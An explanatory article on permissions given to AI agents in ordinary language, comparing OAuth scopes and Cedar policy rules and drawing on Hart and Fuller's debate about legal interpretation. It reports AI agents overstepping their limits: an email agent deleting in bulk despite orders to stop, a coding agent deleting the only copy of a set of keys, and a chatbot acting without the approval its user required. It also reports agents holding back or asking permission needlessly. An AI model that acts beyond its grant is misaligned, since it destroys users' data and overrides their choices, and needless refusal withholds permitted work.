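# Permissions written in natural language for people and AI models to interpret

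## What a permission is and who has to read it

A permission lets one party do something that would otherwise be off limits, often on behalf of the party that gives it. In most software, a permission is a setting, such as whether an app may read the calendar, and a program checks the setting each time the app tries. AI systems that carry out tasks also rely on a much older kind of permission, given in ordinary sentences. The sentences that tell a system what to do also have to determine how far it may go in doing it. Unlike a setting, these sentences have to be interpreted, and a language model now does much of the interpreting.

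An *agent* is an AI system that acts through tools such as email, files, a browser or payments. The *grantor* is the person or organisation that gives it a permission. A *tool call* is one concrete action the agent requests, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The model inside the agent produces only text. It writes the name of a tool and the details of the action, and a surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, the model picks and calls tools based on its own understanding of the context, though the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 such tools in public repositories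 between November 2024 and February 2026.

The *scope* of a permission is the set of actions it covers. A *machine-checkable scope* is one that a program can apply without judgment, such as "may read messages, may not send them". A *natural-language scope* is written in ordinary sentences. *Enforcement* means letting a tool call through or stopping it. The software around the model does this, so a sentence addressed to the model doesn't enforce anything by itself.

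Suppose a user types this to an assistant with access to a mailbox, a browser and a saved payment card: "Tidy up my old email and book me something reasonable for the Lisbon conference." This is both a request and a permission. Tidying a mailbox normally means removing email from it, and booking normally means spending money, so the user has allowed some of each. But the user hasn't given a cut-off date for "old" or a price for "reasonable", and "something" could mean a hotel room, a flight or both.

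### Consent screens, approval prompts and standing rules

Before the assistant can access the mailbox, the user has probably clicked through a *consent screen*, which lists what an application will be able to do once connected. The connection often uses OAuth, a protocol for granting one service limited access to another. The mail provider writes the list and its servers enforce it. The widest Gmail permission is worded "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail", and Google advises developers to request it only if their application must delete mail without first moving it to the trash. The user accepts the screen once, before there is any task, so the permission applies to newsletters and personal letters alike.

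An *approval prompt* appears during the task and concerns one action. For example, the assistant asks to pay €310 for two nights at a named hotel, and the user allows or denies it. The great advantage of this form is that only the action itself needs interpreting. However, each prompt interrupts the user, and people who see many prompts may stop reading them.

A *standing rule* covers all later actions of a given kind. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Only "allow" and "never" decide in advance whether the agent may act, since "ask" still requires an approval prompt for each action. Yan also distinguishes whether the task calls for an action from whether the user wants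 to be consulted about it. For example, paying for a room in Lisbon is within what the user requested, but the user may still want to see the price first.

Products mix these forms, not always visibly, and a model's interpretation of a prompt can replace the approval step a user chose. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

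### The mailbox in numbers

A single sentence granting permission can be described by at least three sets of actions, which may differ. The *intended scope*, *I*, is the set of actions the grantor meant to allow. The *construed scope*, *C*, is the set that a reader, human or model, takes the permission to allow. The *enforced scope*, *E*, is the set that the surrounding system actually allows.

Suppose the user's mailbox holds 10,000 messages, and each possible deletion counts as one action. The user meant "old email" to cover advertising and expired notifications from more than two years ago, which comes to 2,000 messages. The assistant interprets "old" as more than a year old and "tidy up" as covering anything without a star, but it excludes messages with attachments. It therefore believes it may delete 3,500 messages. The system would permit it to delete all 10,000, because the user accepted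 the consent screen that grants the widest access.

| | Assistant took the deletion to be allowed | Assistant took it to be off limits |
|---|---|---|
| User meant to allow it | 1,800 | 200 |
| User did not mean to allow it | 1,700 | 6,300 |

*Overreach* is what the agent does outside the intended scope. If *D* is the set of actions done, then overreach is *D* ∖ *I*, the actions in *D* that are not in *I*. An assistant that takes every action its reading allows deletes 3,500 messages, and 1,700 of those deletions are overreach. Enforcement stops none of them. The sizes of the sets are a poor guide to overreach, because a reading that allowed exactly 2,000 deletions could still allow the wrong 2,000.

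Suppose we add a rule that a program can check, which forbids deleting mail from anyone in the user's contacts. The rule protects 1,200 of the 1,700 messages that the user wanted to keep, but also 100 unwanted chain letters from a cousin. The assistant's interpretation has not changed, but the enforced scope has shrunk. The assistant now deletes 2,200 messages, 500 of them wrongly, and leaves 300 unwanted ones in place.

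Real cases have the same structure. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a casual request to clean up a folder of five files. The request covered only the two that were rubbish. One of the other three was the only copy of a set of live passwords and keys. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted all five. Three of those deletions were overreach, but the automatic check for task success still passed.

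In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, to look through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account and screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced, it began deleting in bulk and continued while she typed orders to stop. She had not meant to permit any deletions, so every one was overreach.

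An agent can overreach without causing damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented user, Emily, whose request resembles Yue's. Her agent deletes only promotions, so she loses nothing of value, but it has still made a decision she had reserved for herself. The paper also distinguishes ability from permission. In its test environment, agents can delete files that nobody gave them permission to delete, which is a case of *E* being larger than *I*.

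Definitions of an unauthorised action differ in how much reading they include. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action only if it changes something or reads from a place on a list of sensitive locations. Yan's definition is broader and includes an agent that reads bank activity to help with a trip budget. Under it, an assistant that opened the user's statements to work out what "reasonable" means would have overreached before booking anything. The broader definition fits *D* ∖ *I* better, because a person can intend for something to stay unread as well as undeleted.

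A reader can also construe a permission's scope too narrowly. The assistant that left the 200 unwanted messages alone did this, as does one that refuses to book any hotel until it has a maximum price. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit posts. Action outside the task made up 7.5% of them and needless requests for permission 1.2%, but people are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models judged proposed actions, and each held back in 19% to 29% of the trials in which human annotators would have gone ahead.

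The intended scope is the hardest of the three to observe. The enforced scope is in the software, and tests can reveal much of the construed scope, but the user may never have thought about old receipts until they vanished. In such cases, "what the grantor meant" is what the grantor would have answered if asked, and researchers have to approximate it. Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases and wrote down which actions fall outside the instruction for each task. Pochampally had three annotators label each of 156 short scenarios with one of four responses: act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on 7. This uncertainty carries over to published rates of overreach, especially for requests as loose as the Lisbon one.

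### Why there are several readers

When a permission is a setting, the grantor chooses it and a program checks it. A permission written as a sentence has to be interpreted, first by the grantor, who has some idea of what their own words cover, and then by the model that acts on it. Often a separate *reviewing model* now also reads it to judge whether an action is authorised.

Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, rules that forbid an action or require asking the user take effect first, and the reviewing model judges much of what remains. It receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic removes the acting model's own explanations so that they cannot sway the verdict. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel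 versions of a code project). The agent took this to include the copies on a remote server and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed the reviewing model to block that command, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces auto mode as the standard setting on four of the company's subscription plans.

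Agents also hand work to other agents, which adds readers further from the permission's source. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so anything the first agent added looks fully authorised. Anthropic tries to catch this problem by reviewing the handover itself.

The last reader is whoever judges the agent's actions afterwards, such as the user opening the mailbox the next morning, an employer, or perhaps a court. This reader can also be a model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a model to go through a finished transcript message by message and sort the agent's actions into types, including requested work, necessary side effects, expansions of scope and destructive shortcuts. Under its grading instructions, an explicit "yes, go ahead" from the user part-way through changes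 what counts as permitted. A judge of this kind has a record of what the agent did, which the user did not have when typing the request. After Yue's case, Ahmed (2026) asked in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* whether the user, the developer or the lack of regulation is responsible for such an outcome.

The Lisbon booking shows how differently these readers can interpret the same word. The user had €120 a night in mind. The assistant finds a room near the venue at €240 and considers that reasonable for a conference week. A reviewing model might block the payment because the user named no hotel, or approve it because the user asked for a booking. If an employer is paying, its accounts department will later apply a travel policy that neither model has seen.

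### Understanding, reading and drift

Permissions of this kind depend first on people understanding what they grant. The user who accepted the widest mail permission and then typed a line about tidying up has given two permissions, one much broader than the other, and may have only the narrower one in mind.

How models read a permission that leaves things open also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations, and agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. That average doesn't show which wordings fail, or whether a model that oversteps has misread the boundary or has recognised it and carried on.

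*Scope creep through reinterpretation* occurs when a permission's construed scope grows over time while its text stays the same. It differs from the "authority creep" that Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, in which a user tires of being interrupted and grants more and more, which widens the permission itself, even if carelessly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a closer category, "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions given for one purpose gradually come to serve broader activities. Yue's inbox may be an extreme related case. By her account, her instruction to wait had worked well on a small test mailbox. The real one was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost the instruction, though she had not changed its wording.

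## Machine-checkable scopes

The rule that protected mail from the user's contacts worked without anyone deciding what "tidy up" means, because a program only had to compare the sender's address with a list. Every machine-checkable scope works this way. It is a function *f* that takes a requested action *a* and some stored data *d*, such as the contact list, and returns "allow" or "deny". The enforced scope is the set of actions that get the answer "allow":

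*E* = { *a* : *f*(*a*, *d*) = allow }

The function has to answer every request, and it has to give the same answer whenever the request, the data and the rules are the same. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing such functions. Cedar's checker denies any request that no rule permits. Its decisions depend on stored data as well as rules. In the paper's example, an application for to-do lists, one rule lets people read a list if they belong to its group of readers. When a user adds the team of interns to that group, every intern can read the list without any change to the rule.

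A program can also compare two such scopes. The first is narrower than the second if *E*₁ ⊆ *E*₂, meaning that the second allows everything the first allows. Cedar's tools turn two sets of rules into a logical formula that has a solution only if one set allows a request that the other denies. In one example, a rewritten rule still stops interns from creating lists, but also stops them from seeing which lists they own. The analysis finds this difference and produces a specific intern and request that show it. Such queries took 75 milliseconds on average.

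### An OAuth grant, step by step

A user who wanted a printing service to fetch photos from another site once had to give it the site's password, and the service could then do anything the user could. OAuth 2.0, which Hardt (2012) specifies, replaces the password with a limited credential. For the assistant in the Lisbon example, the grant goes as follows:

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the mail provider's authorization server, along with the scopes it wants. Each scope is a short string, such as `gmail.readonly`.
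2. The server asks the user to log in and displays the consent screen, and the user accepts or refuses.
3. If the user accepts, the server sends back a single-use code, which should last ten minutes at most. The assistant exchanges it for an *access token*, a string that stands for the permission.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request.

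The authorization server may grant less access than the application requested. When the application renews its token, it may request a smaller scope, but never one the user didn't grant.

OAuth leaves each service to define its own scope strings and decide which operations they cover. The specification called the scope value a list of "space-delimited, case-sensitive strings", which a reader found confusing. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2021) records a correction to "a space-delimited list of case-sensitive strings", while the formal grammar printed beside that sentence needed no correction.

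### Adding an amount and a payee

A string such as "make payments" leaves out how much and to whom. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard also known as RFC 9396, add a structured request with named fields. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". With the Lisbon hotel in its place, the core of the request would be:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
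  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "310.00" },
  "creditorName": "Hotel Example",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the hotel's account number)" }
}
```

The authorization server must reject the request if it contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. Otherwise it asks the user to consent to this payment and ties the approved details to the token. The bank's payment service receives the same details and checks the payment against them, so the permission does not cover a €310 payment to another hotel.

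Comparing two of these requests is harder than checking one. If a request lists "read" and "write" next to "contacts" and "photos", it covers all four combinations, so an application that wants only to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate objects. "Write" may also include "read" in one service but not in another. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore offer no standard way to tell which of two arbitrary requests is broader. The format also lacks a standard way to describe the request types. Zehavi (2026) proposes one in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, but for now developers depend on separate agreements with each service.

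### A rule in a policy language

A policy language lets someone set conditions in advance, before any particular payment exists. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that puts a gateway between agents and their tools and checks each tool call against Cedar rules. A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid", then names who may do what to which resource, and can end with conditions. For the hotel, a rule might be:

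```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayHotel", resource)
when {
  context.input.city == "Lisbon" &&
  context.input.nights <= 2 &&
  context.input.pricePerNight <= 120
};
```

When the assistant requests a payment, the gateway takes the city, the number of nights and the price from the tool call and checks them against the rule's conditions. It allows a room at €120 and blocks one at €121. A "forbid" rule that matches the same call would override this rule. The rule doesn't specify a hotel, so it covers any room that meets the conditions, and the user does not have to approve each one.

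The gateway checks only what the assistant writes in the call, so a payment entered as €120 passes even if the hotel adds a city tax at the desk.

### The Lisbon request in real scopes

The nearest equivalents to "tidy up my old email" on Google's list of Gmail scopes are these:

| Scope | What it contributes to tidying | What it allows beyond the user's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Finding old mail by date and sender | Seeing who wrote to the user, for every message |
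| `gmail.readonly` | Finding old mail by its content too | Reading every personal letter and the account's settings |
| `gmail.modify` | Moving old mail to the trash | Moving any message to the trash, reading everything, sending mail as the user |
| Full-mail scope | Erasing old mail at once | All of the above, and erasing any message for good |

The best fit is `gmail.modify`. The user meant to allow 2,000 deletions, but this scope lets the assistant put all 10,000 messages in the trash. It also lets the assistant send email, which the user never mentioned. The list has no scope that allows moving mail to the trash without also allowing sending, and none that limits access by date or sender. Adding a second scope cannot help, since each scope only adds access. Still, `gmail.modify` is much safer than the full-mail scope, because the user can get messages back from the trash. The full-mail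 scope allows permanent deletion, which Google's *Method* page warns cannot be undone.

A policy rule could supply the missing cut-off date, but only if the checker has access to the message's date. Google's deletion method takes the user's address and the message's ID. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule on the AWS gateway can refer only to the tool's inputs and to facts about the caller, so a rule placed in front of Google's method could not check the date. A developer could build a different tool that takes a category and a cut-off date and finds the messages itself. Someone would have to ask the user what "old" meant before writing a rule for that tool, but one that allowed "advertising" and "expired notifications" from more than two years ago would come close to the intended 2,000 messages.

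The hotel example has the same problem. The structured payment request must include a payee and an amount, which nobody knows until the assistant searches. If the assistant sends the request after searching, the consent screen becomes an approval prompt. Someone can write the Cedar rule before the search, but only with the €120 figure, which the user had in mind but didn't state.

### Kinds of operation and particular ones

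Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that the mismatch between OAuth and agents is structural. Even when a user gives a specific instruction such as "transfer $100 to Bob", the bank can check only whether the agent may make transfers. The researchers simulated calls that kept the same type of operation but changed the amount or recipient, and every one passed an OAuth-style check.

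Finer scopes are of limited help. A service could offer "transfer up to $500", but it would need a separate scope for each combination of limit, recipient and account. An agent told to pay $100 also isn't authorized to pay $499, but a $500 limit would let it. And a scope written in advance can't state the amount for "a quarter of my Citi balance", because that depends on what another bank reports at the time. Sharma and colleagues accept that a structured request can include the exact amount and payee, but object that each call then needs its own consent. Their alternative, PAuth, derives the permitted calls from the wording of the task.

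The argument is convincing for OAuth scopes as services now define them, and weaker for policy languages, which can already take some account of earlier events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. Another rule caps the total transferred. With a threshold of 3,000, two transfers of 1,000 go through and the gateway denies the third. But the total resets when the caller starts a new session, and AWS warns that such limits don't stop a determined caller. Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of many actions among the field's main unsolved problems.

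A word like "reasonable" presents a different obstacle, because a tool's fields hold text, numbers, or true/false values. A developer could add a field called "reasonable" or "purpose", but the assistant would fill it in, so the check would only repeat the assistant's reading. Matching text is a poor substitute for judgment. Cedar's text conditions support only simple wildcards, according to AWS's *Limitations*, and a pattern that looks for "sale" in a subject line would catch both advertising and a sister's email about the sale of her house. A more powerful pattern language would have the same problem.

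Machine-checkable rules work much better for *resource scoping*, which limits the files, accounts or sites an agent can use, than for *task scoping*, which limits what it may do with them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) draws this distinction and recommends structured rules for resources as the foundation, because resources can be listed and grouped in advance, while open-ended tasks are hard to list. The paper adds that the rules can grow long and that developers have to rewrite them for each new system. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that one task can require several distinct permissions. An assistant that may read a confidential record does not automatically have permission to send it to an outside service for processing, even if that is the quickest way to write the report the user requested. They also surveyed the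 common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, and found that these cover only coarse scopes.

### When no scope is the smallest

Hardt tells developers to request the minimal scope their application needs, and Google tells them to choose the most narrowly focused one. Both recommendations assume that a smallest sufficient scope exists. Xu (2026) checked this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of which permissions authorise which operations. The Microsoft tables cover 919 named permissions for Graph, the company's interface to services such as Outlook and Teams. The Google tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 services.

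For each scope *s*, Xu took *M*(*s*), the set of operations it authorises. A grant *F* is a set of one or more scopes, and its footprint *A*(*F*) is everything those scopes authorise together:

*A*(*F*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), for all *s* in *F*

If a task requires the set of operations *T*, a grant *F* is sufficient when *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). It is minimal when no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside *A*(*F*). A task can have several minimal grants, each authorising something the others don't. Xu calls these grants incomparable because set inclusion does not rank them.

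The `bigquery` and `cloud-platform.read-only` scopes are each sufficient for reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. The `bigquery` scope authorises 286 operations in 10 services, while `cloud-platform.read-only` authorises 565 operations in 27 services. By Xu's count, 144 of the `bigquery` operations change something, compared with 61 for `cloud-platform.read-only`. A grantor would probably prefer `bigquery` if they were worried about leaks, and `cloud-platform.read-only` if they were worried about damage.

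Xu generated tasks from the way each catalogue groups its operations, and enumerated the minimal grants exactly.

| | Microsoft Graph | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a single smallest grant | 29.8–33.3% | 3.2% |
| Incomparable pairs that a privilege scale puts at the same level | 67.4–74.4% | 90.7–98.7% |
| Incomparable pairs that two risk measures rank in opposite orders | 15.7–23.4% | 28.7% |

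The last two Microsoft figures cover only the two main ways of granting access, because the third had just 13 such pairs. The Microsoft column uses the company's own privilege scale, which runs from 1 to 4. Google doesn't publish a scale, so Xu reconstructed one from a test of AI agents. The four risk measures are the number of operations a grant authorises, the number of changes it allows, the number of services it reaches, and whether it includes administrative powers.

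Privilege scales can hide large differences. Microsoft's table lists one permission for managing a kind of access grant that reaches 355 operations and another that reaches 11, both at level 4. The scale is coarse in general, and in about 61% of pairs where one grant was larger than the other, both had the same level.

Xu then tested AI models, which increasingly choose scopes themselves. Six leading models, told to add as little authority as possible, chose from lists of minimal and larger grants. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but only 66.7% of their choices were smallest on all four risk measures. In 22.1%, another option was at least as good on every measure and better on one. In a separate test, all the options were minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names. They picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time, and 79.9% of the time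 once Xu told them how many operations each grant authorised. Models apparently learn rather little from a permission's name about how much it allows.

These rates were calculated from catalogues, and nobody knows how often working agents' tasks involve the groups of operations that cause the problem. The gap between Microsoft and Google suggests that the rates depend heavily on how a provider divides up its scopes. A provider could remove any particular tie by adding a scope that covers only what the competing grants share. Until it does, anyone following the rule "use the least privilege" still has to choose which risk to accept. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems right, though it gives the approver more to interpret.

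### The string and its label

The person who approves a scope normally reads a sentence describing it. Google's description of `gmail.modify` begins "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account" and doesn't mention moving mail to the trash, the only power the tidying requires. A user could accept this wording without learning that the assistant can empty the inbox, or refuse it because tidying email shouldn't involve sending any. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, the full-mail scope also lets programs connect through the older mail protocols IMAP, SMTP and POP3, but the description shown to users omits this.

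Under the standards, each service chooses the wording it shows users. Hardt says that the authorization server should tell the user about the scope and how long it lasts, and that reviewing this information is up to the user. Under RFC 9396, each service also decides how to present the structured fields. For the same token, one bank might display the hotel's name, the amount and the account number, while another displays a line about "a payment" above a button.

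When users consent to a machine-checkable scope, they agree to a natural-language version of it, a sentence that someone at the company wrote to summarise the table of operations the server applies. How well users understand these sentences has to be tested. The provider can also attach new operations to a scope string later without changing the string.

### In what sense the scopes are unambiguous

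*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* calls structured permissions "unambiguous and deterministic" and contrasts them with phrases such as "sensitive data", which readers interpret differently. This is correct as a description of the check. Two servers with the same Cedar rules and the same data will always make the same decision about a tool call, and the wording of an email cannot change it. This is an advantage over asking a model to decide, and it holds even when the agent has been tricked.

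But the check fixes only *E*, the enforced scope, which may differ from *I*, the intended scope. In the paper's example, a user asks for an agent to have access to the directories about a project but not to the financial folders, and a model turns this into a rule that denies access to "financials2023". The rule gives a definite answer for every folder, but that answer may be wrong for a folder called "invoices", if the project has one. The paper has the user review the rule before it takes effect, so the match between *E* and *I* depends on the user noticing what the rule leaves out. Zhou and Zhang make the general point that such rules are correct only if the translation preserves the intended restriction.

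Mistakes of this kind can occur even when the request is clear and no model is involved. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are "limited to $500 or less". AWS presents the rule beneath it as enforcing this requirement, but the rule's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`. The gateway would always refuse a refund of exactly $500, even though the requirement allows it.

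Cedar's comparison tool could expose this error, but only after someone had written a second version of the rule with `<=` in place of `<`. The tool would then report that the two versions differ on a $500 refund. A person would have to decide which version was right, because the tool only compares rules with each other and the requirement exists only as an English sentence.

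## Natural-language scopes

In AWS's example, even a phrase as clear as "$500 or less" became the wrong rule. The Lisbon request is much less clear, for several reasons. It helps to separate them because asking the user a question removes some kinds of doubt completely but hardly reduces others.

### Four sources of doubt

An expression is *ambiguous* when it has several distinct meanings. "My old email" can mean messages from long ago or an account the user has stopped using, so an assistant with access to both accounts could tidy the wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the word for cases like this, though people often use it for any unclear phrase. There is no meaning halfway between the two. If the assistant can't tell from the context which one the user meant, it has to ask, and the answer resolves the ambiguity.

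*Vagueness* is the lack of a sharp edge. A ten-year-old message is old and yesterday's isn't, but no particular day turns one into the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats a vague adjective such as "tall" as "taller than *t*", where *t* is a threshold that the word leaves open and that differs between speakers. "Old" then means "older than *t*". Suppose the assistant guesses that the user's threshold is about 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months on a bell curve. The probability that a message *a* months old counts as old is then

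P(*t* < *a*) = Φ((*a* − 24) / 6)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16% for a message of 18 months and 84% for one of 30 months. If wrongly deleting a message is *L* times as bad as leaving an unwanted one in place, the assistant should delete only when the probability exceeds *L* / (1 + *L*). With *L* = 9, the message has to be about 32 months old. With *L* = 1, 24 months is enough. So an assistant can act sensibly on a vague word without knowing the threshold, but it needs some idea of what a mistake would cost, and the user hasn't mentioned that either.

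"Reasonable" is harder to interpret than "old" because it is vague in several dimensions. A room can be cheap but far from the venue, or close but impossible to cancel, and the word doesn't specify which of these features matter or how to weigh them.

*Omission* is simpler. The user gave no spending limit. "Something" is also an omission, because its meaning is clear but it doesn't specify a room or a flight. Readers fill such gaps from the setting, usually without noticing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person who orders filet mignon expects it cooked in a restaurant but raw at a butcher's shop. An assistant that has mostly seen business travel may fill the missing price limit with a business traveller's budget.

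*Open texture* is the doubt that arises in cases nobody foresaw. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people couldn't communicate, but that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds it. Logic alone can't decide those cases, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

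Careful drafting would settle whether the ban covers bicycles, because anyone writing the rule could have thought of them. But drafting can't settle every case, as Hart explains in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't settled all of their own aims. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had chosen quiet over cars, but had never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When the toy car turns up, they have to choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite.

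Suppose the organisers move the Lisbon conference to Porto an hour after the user types the request. The intended scope *I* may not settle whether the permission covers a hotel room in Porto. Asking what the grantor would have said works well when the grantor has a view but didn't state it. Here the user would have to make a new decision, and predicting that decision correctly is different from interpreting what the user permitted.

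### What ordinary language adds

Permissions written as sentences leave many sources of doubt, but they can express things that a list of operations can't, such as purposes. A reader who sees "for the Lisbon conference" can work out the dates, the city and a sensible distance from the venue, even though the user listed none of them.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that look easy. He asked whether the park rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but that hardly settles the question. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow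 but isn't yet asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger and fine the man with the blanket without being unfaithful to the law.

Fuller's example is both attractive and worrying for permissions. Reading by purpose frees a man whom the words cover, but it also catches one whom they don't. It can likewise narrow a permission or widen it. An assistant that reads by purpose will spare an old message that contains a tax receipt, but it may also cancel the user's subscriptions because they keep filling the mailbox it was meant to tidy.

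Better command of the language doesn't guarantee agreement either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case about a chicken coop on wheels. The law required vehicles on the road to have pneumatic tyres, and the coop had none. The magistrates and the Lord Chief Justice understood the word "vehicle" equally well, but they disagreed about whether the law applied because they disagreed about what Parliament had done by making the rule, given its aim of protecting road surfaces. The appeal court sent the case back with instructions to convict. Two capable models could disagree about an email permission in the same way.

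A rule in ordinary language can also have exceptions that nobody has listed. Hart notes that a careful driver stops, looks and listens, unless perhaps a man is bleeding to death in the back of the car. Most people would accept that exception even if nobody had written it down. A Cedar rule can have only the exceptions that its author thought of and that the available data can express.

Finally, natural language can express standards such as "reasonable care", "a fair rate" or "a safe system of work". According to Hart, legislatures use these when circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule. Sometimes they have a specialist body write detailed rules for each industry. In other areas, such as negligence, they let people judge for themselves what is reasonable, and a court corrects them afterwards. People may then learn what the standard required only after they have violated it. This is tolerable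 when an AI model books a hotel room with free cancellation, since the user can object to the price the next morning, but much worse when the room is non-refundable.

Hart also says that fixed rules work better for acts that matter so much that few circumstances change anyone's view of them. His example is killing, which the law forbids with a short list of exceptions. For most users, permanently deleting personal mail is probably such an act, unlike choosing a hotel.

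### Three roles for the same sentence

A system can use the sentence "Don't book anything expensive without checking with me" in three ways, and the word "expensive" causes a different problem in each.

The sentence can be an *instruction* to the acting model, which reads it along with everything else and considers it when choosing tool calls. The enforced scope doesn't change, so if the model misreads the sentence, or the software drops it from the conversation as happened with Yue's inbox, the payment goes through.

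A natural-language scope can be a criterion that a reviewing model applies to a proposed payment. The enforced scope then depends on the model's interpretation, which might be stricter or looser than the user's and might vary between two similar payments.

A natural-language permission can also be *source text* for a rule. For example, a person or a model decides once, before the task, that "expensive" means more than €150 a night, and a program applies that limit from then on. Someone can inspect and correct the figure, but it applies in every city and season, even during a week when a large conference has filled every cheaper room.

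The same sentence can have more than one role at once. For example, a user might put it in the prompt, have a reviewing model apply it, and also set a firm cap on the payment card.

### Permission text in current products

Makers of programming agents have gone furthest with the second of these uses, in which people write sentences for a reviewing model. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to tell Claude Code's reviewing model which code repositories, storage and web domains an organisation trusts. Users and administrators write entries under four headings: `environment`, `allow`, `soft_deny` and `hard_deny`. Their entries combine, and a developer can add to an administrator's entries but can't remove them. However, an `allow` entry counts as an exception to the `soft_deny` entries, so a developer can apparently write an exception to an administrator's `soft_deny` entry. The reviewing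 model doesn't read entries from a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the permission text is a single block of free-form prose. OpenAI's *Auto-review* tells users to copy the entire default policy and edit it to suit their risks. An organisation can set its own text, which takes precedence over the user's. A user can override a refusal, but the override allows only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing model can still refuse the retry under the policy.

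Qwen Code, a programming agent from Alibaba, has separate lists of "allow" and "deny" hints. Its *Auto Mode* documentation describes them as "natural-language descriptions, not rule patterns". The software adds them to the reviewing model's instructions. One sample hint allows reading any file under a named folder, which a program could check. Another allows "cleaning build artifacts" (deleting files that software generated) in either of two folders. A person or model has to judge which files this covers, because someone may have saved a file there by hand.

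Longer policy text should reduce doubt about what is permitted, since it can cover more cases and give more examples. Hart's argument about legal interpretation suggests that it can't remove all doubt, because rules for interpreting other rules also use general words that need interpreting.

### Specification, derivation and enforcement

Research proposals use sentences in more varied ways than these products. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, that apply individual users' permissions to agents, and compared them at three stages. *Specification* is the form the permission takes, first for the user and then inside the system. It can be a sentence, a security label, a choice from a menu, a structured rule or a program, and some systems ask the user for nothing. *Derivation* is the step from the user's version to the internal one. A model may predict the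 permission from the task or compile it from what the user wrote, or the system may translate the user's version by a fixed procedure or use it unchanged. *Enforcement* is how the system detects violations while the agent is working.

The three roles of a sentence fit into this scheme as follows:

| Role of the sentence | Who interprets it, and when | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The acting model, throughout the task | Enforcement: none, beyond the agent's own compliance |
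| Criterion | A reviewing model, at each action it checks | Enforcement: AI guardrail |
| Source text | A model, before the program checks anything | Derivation: AI-compiled |

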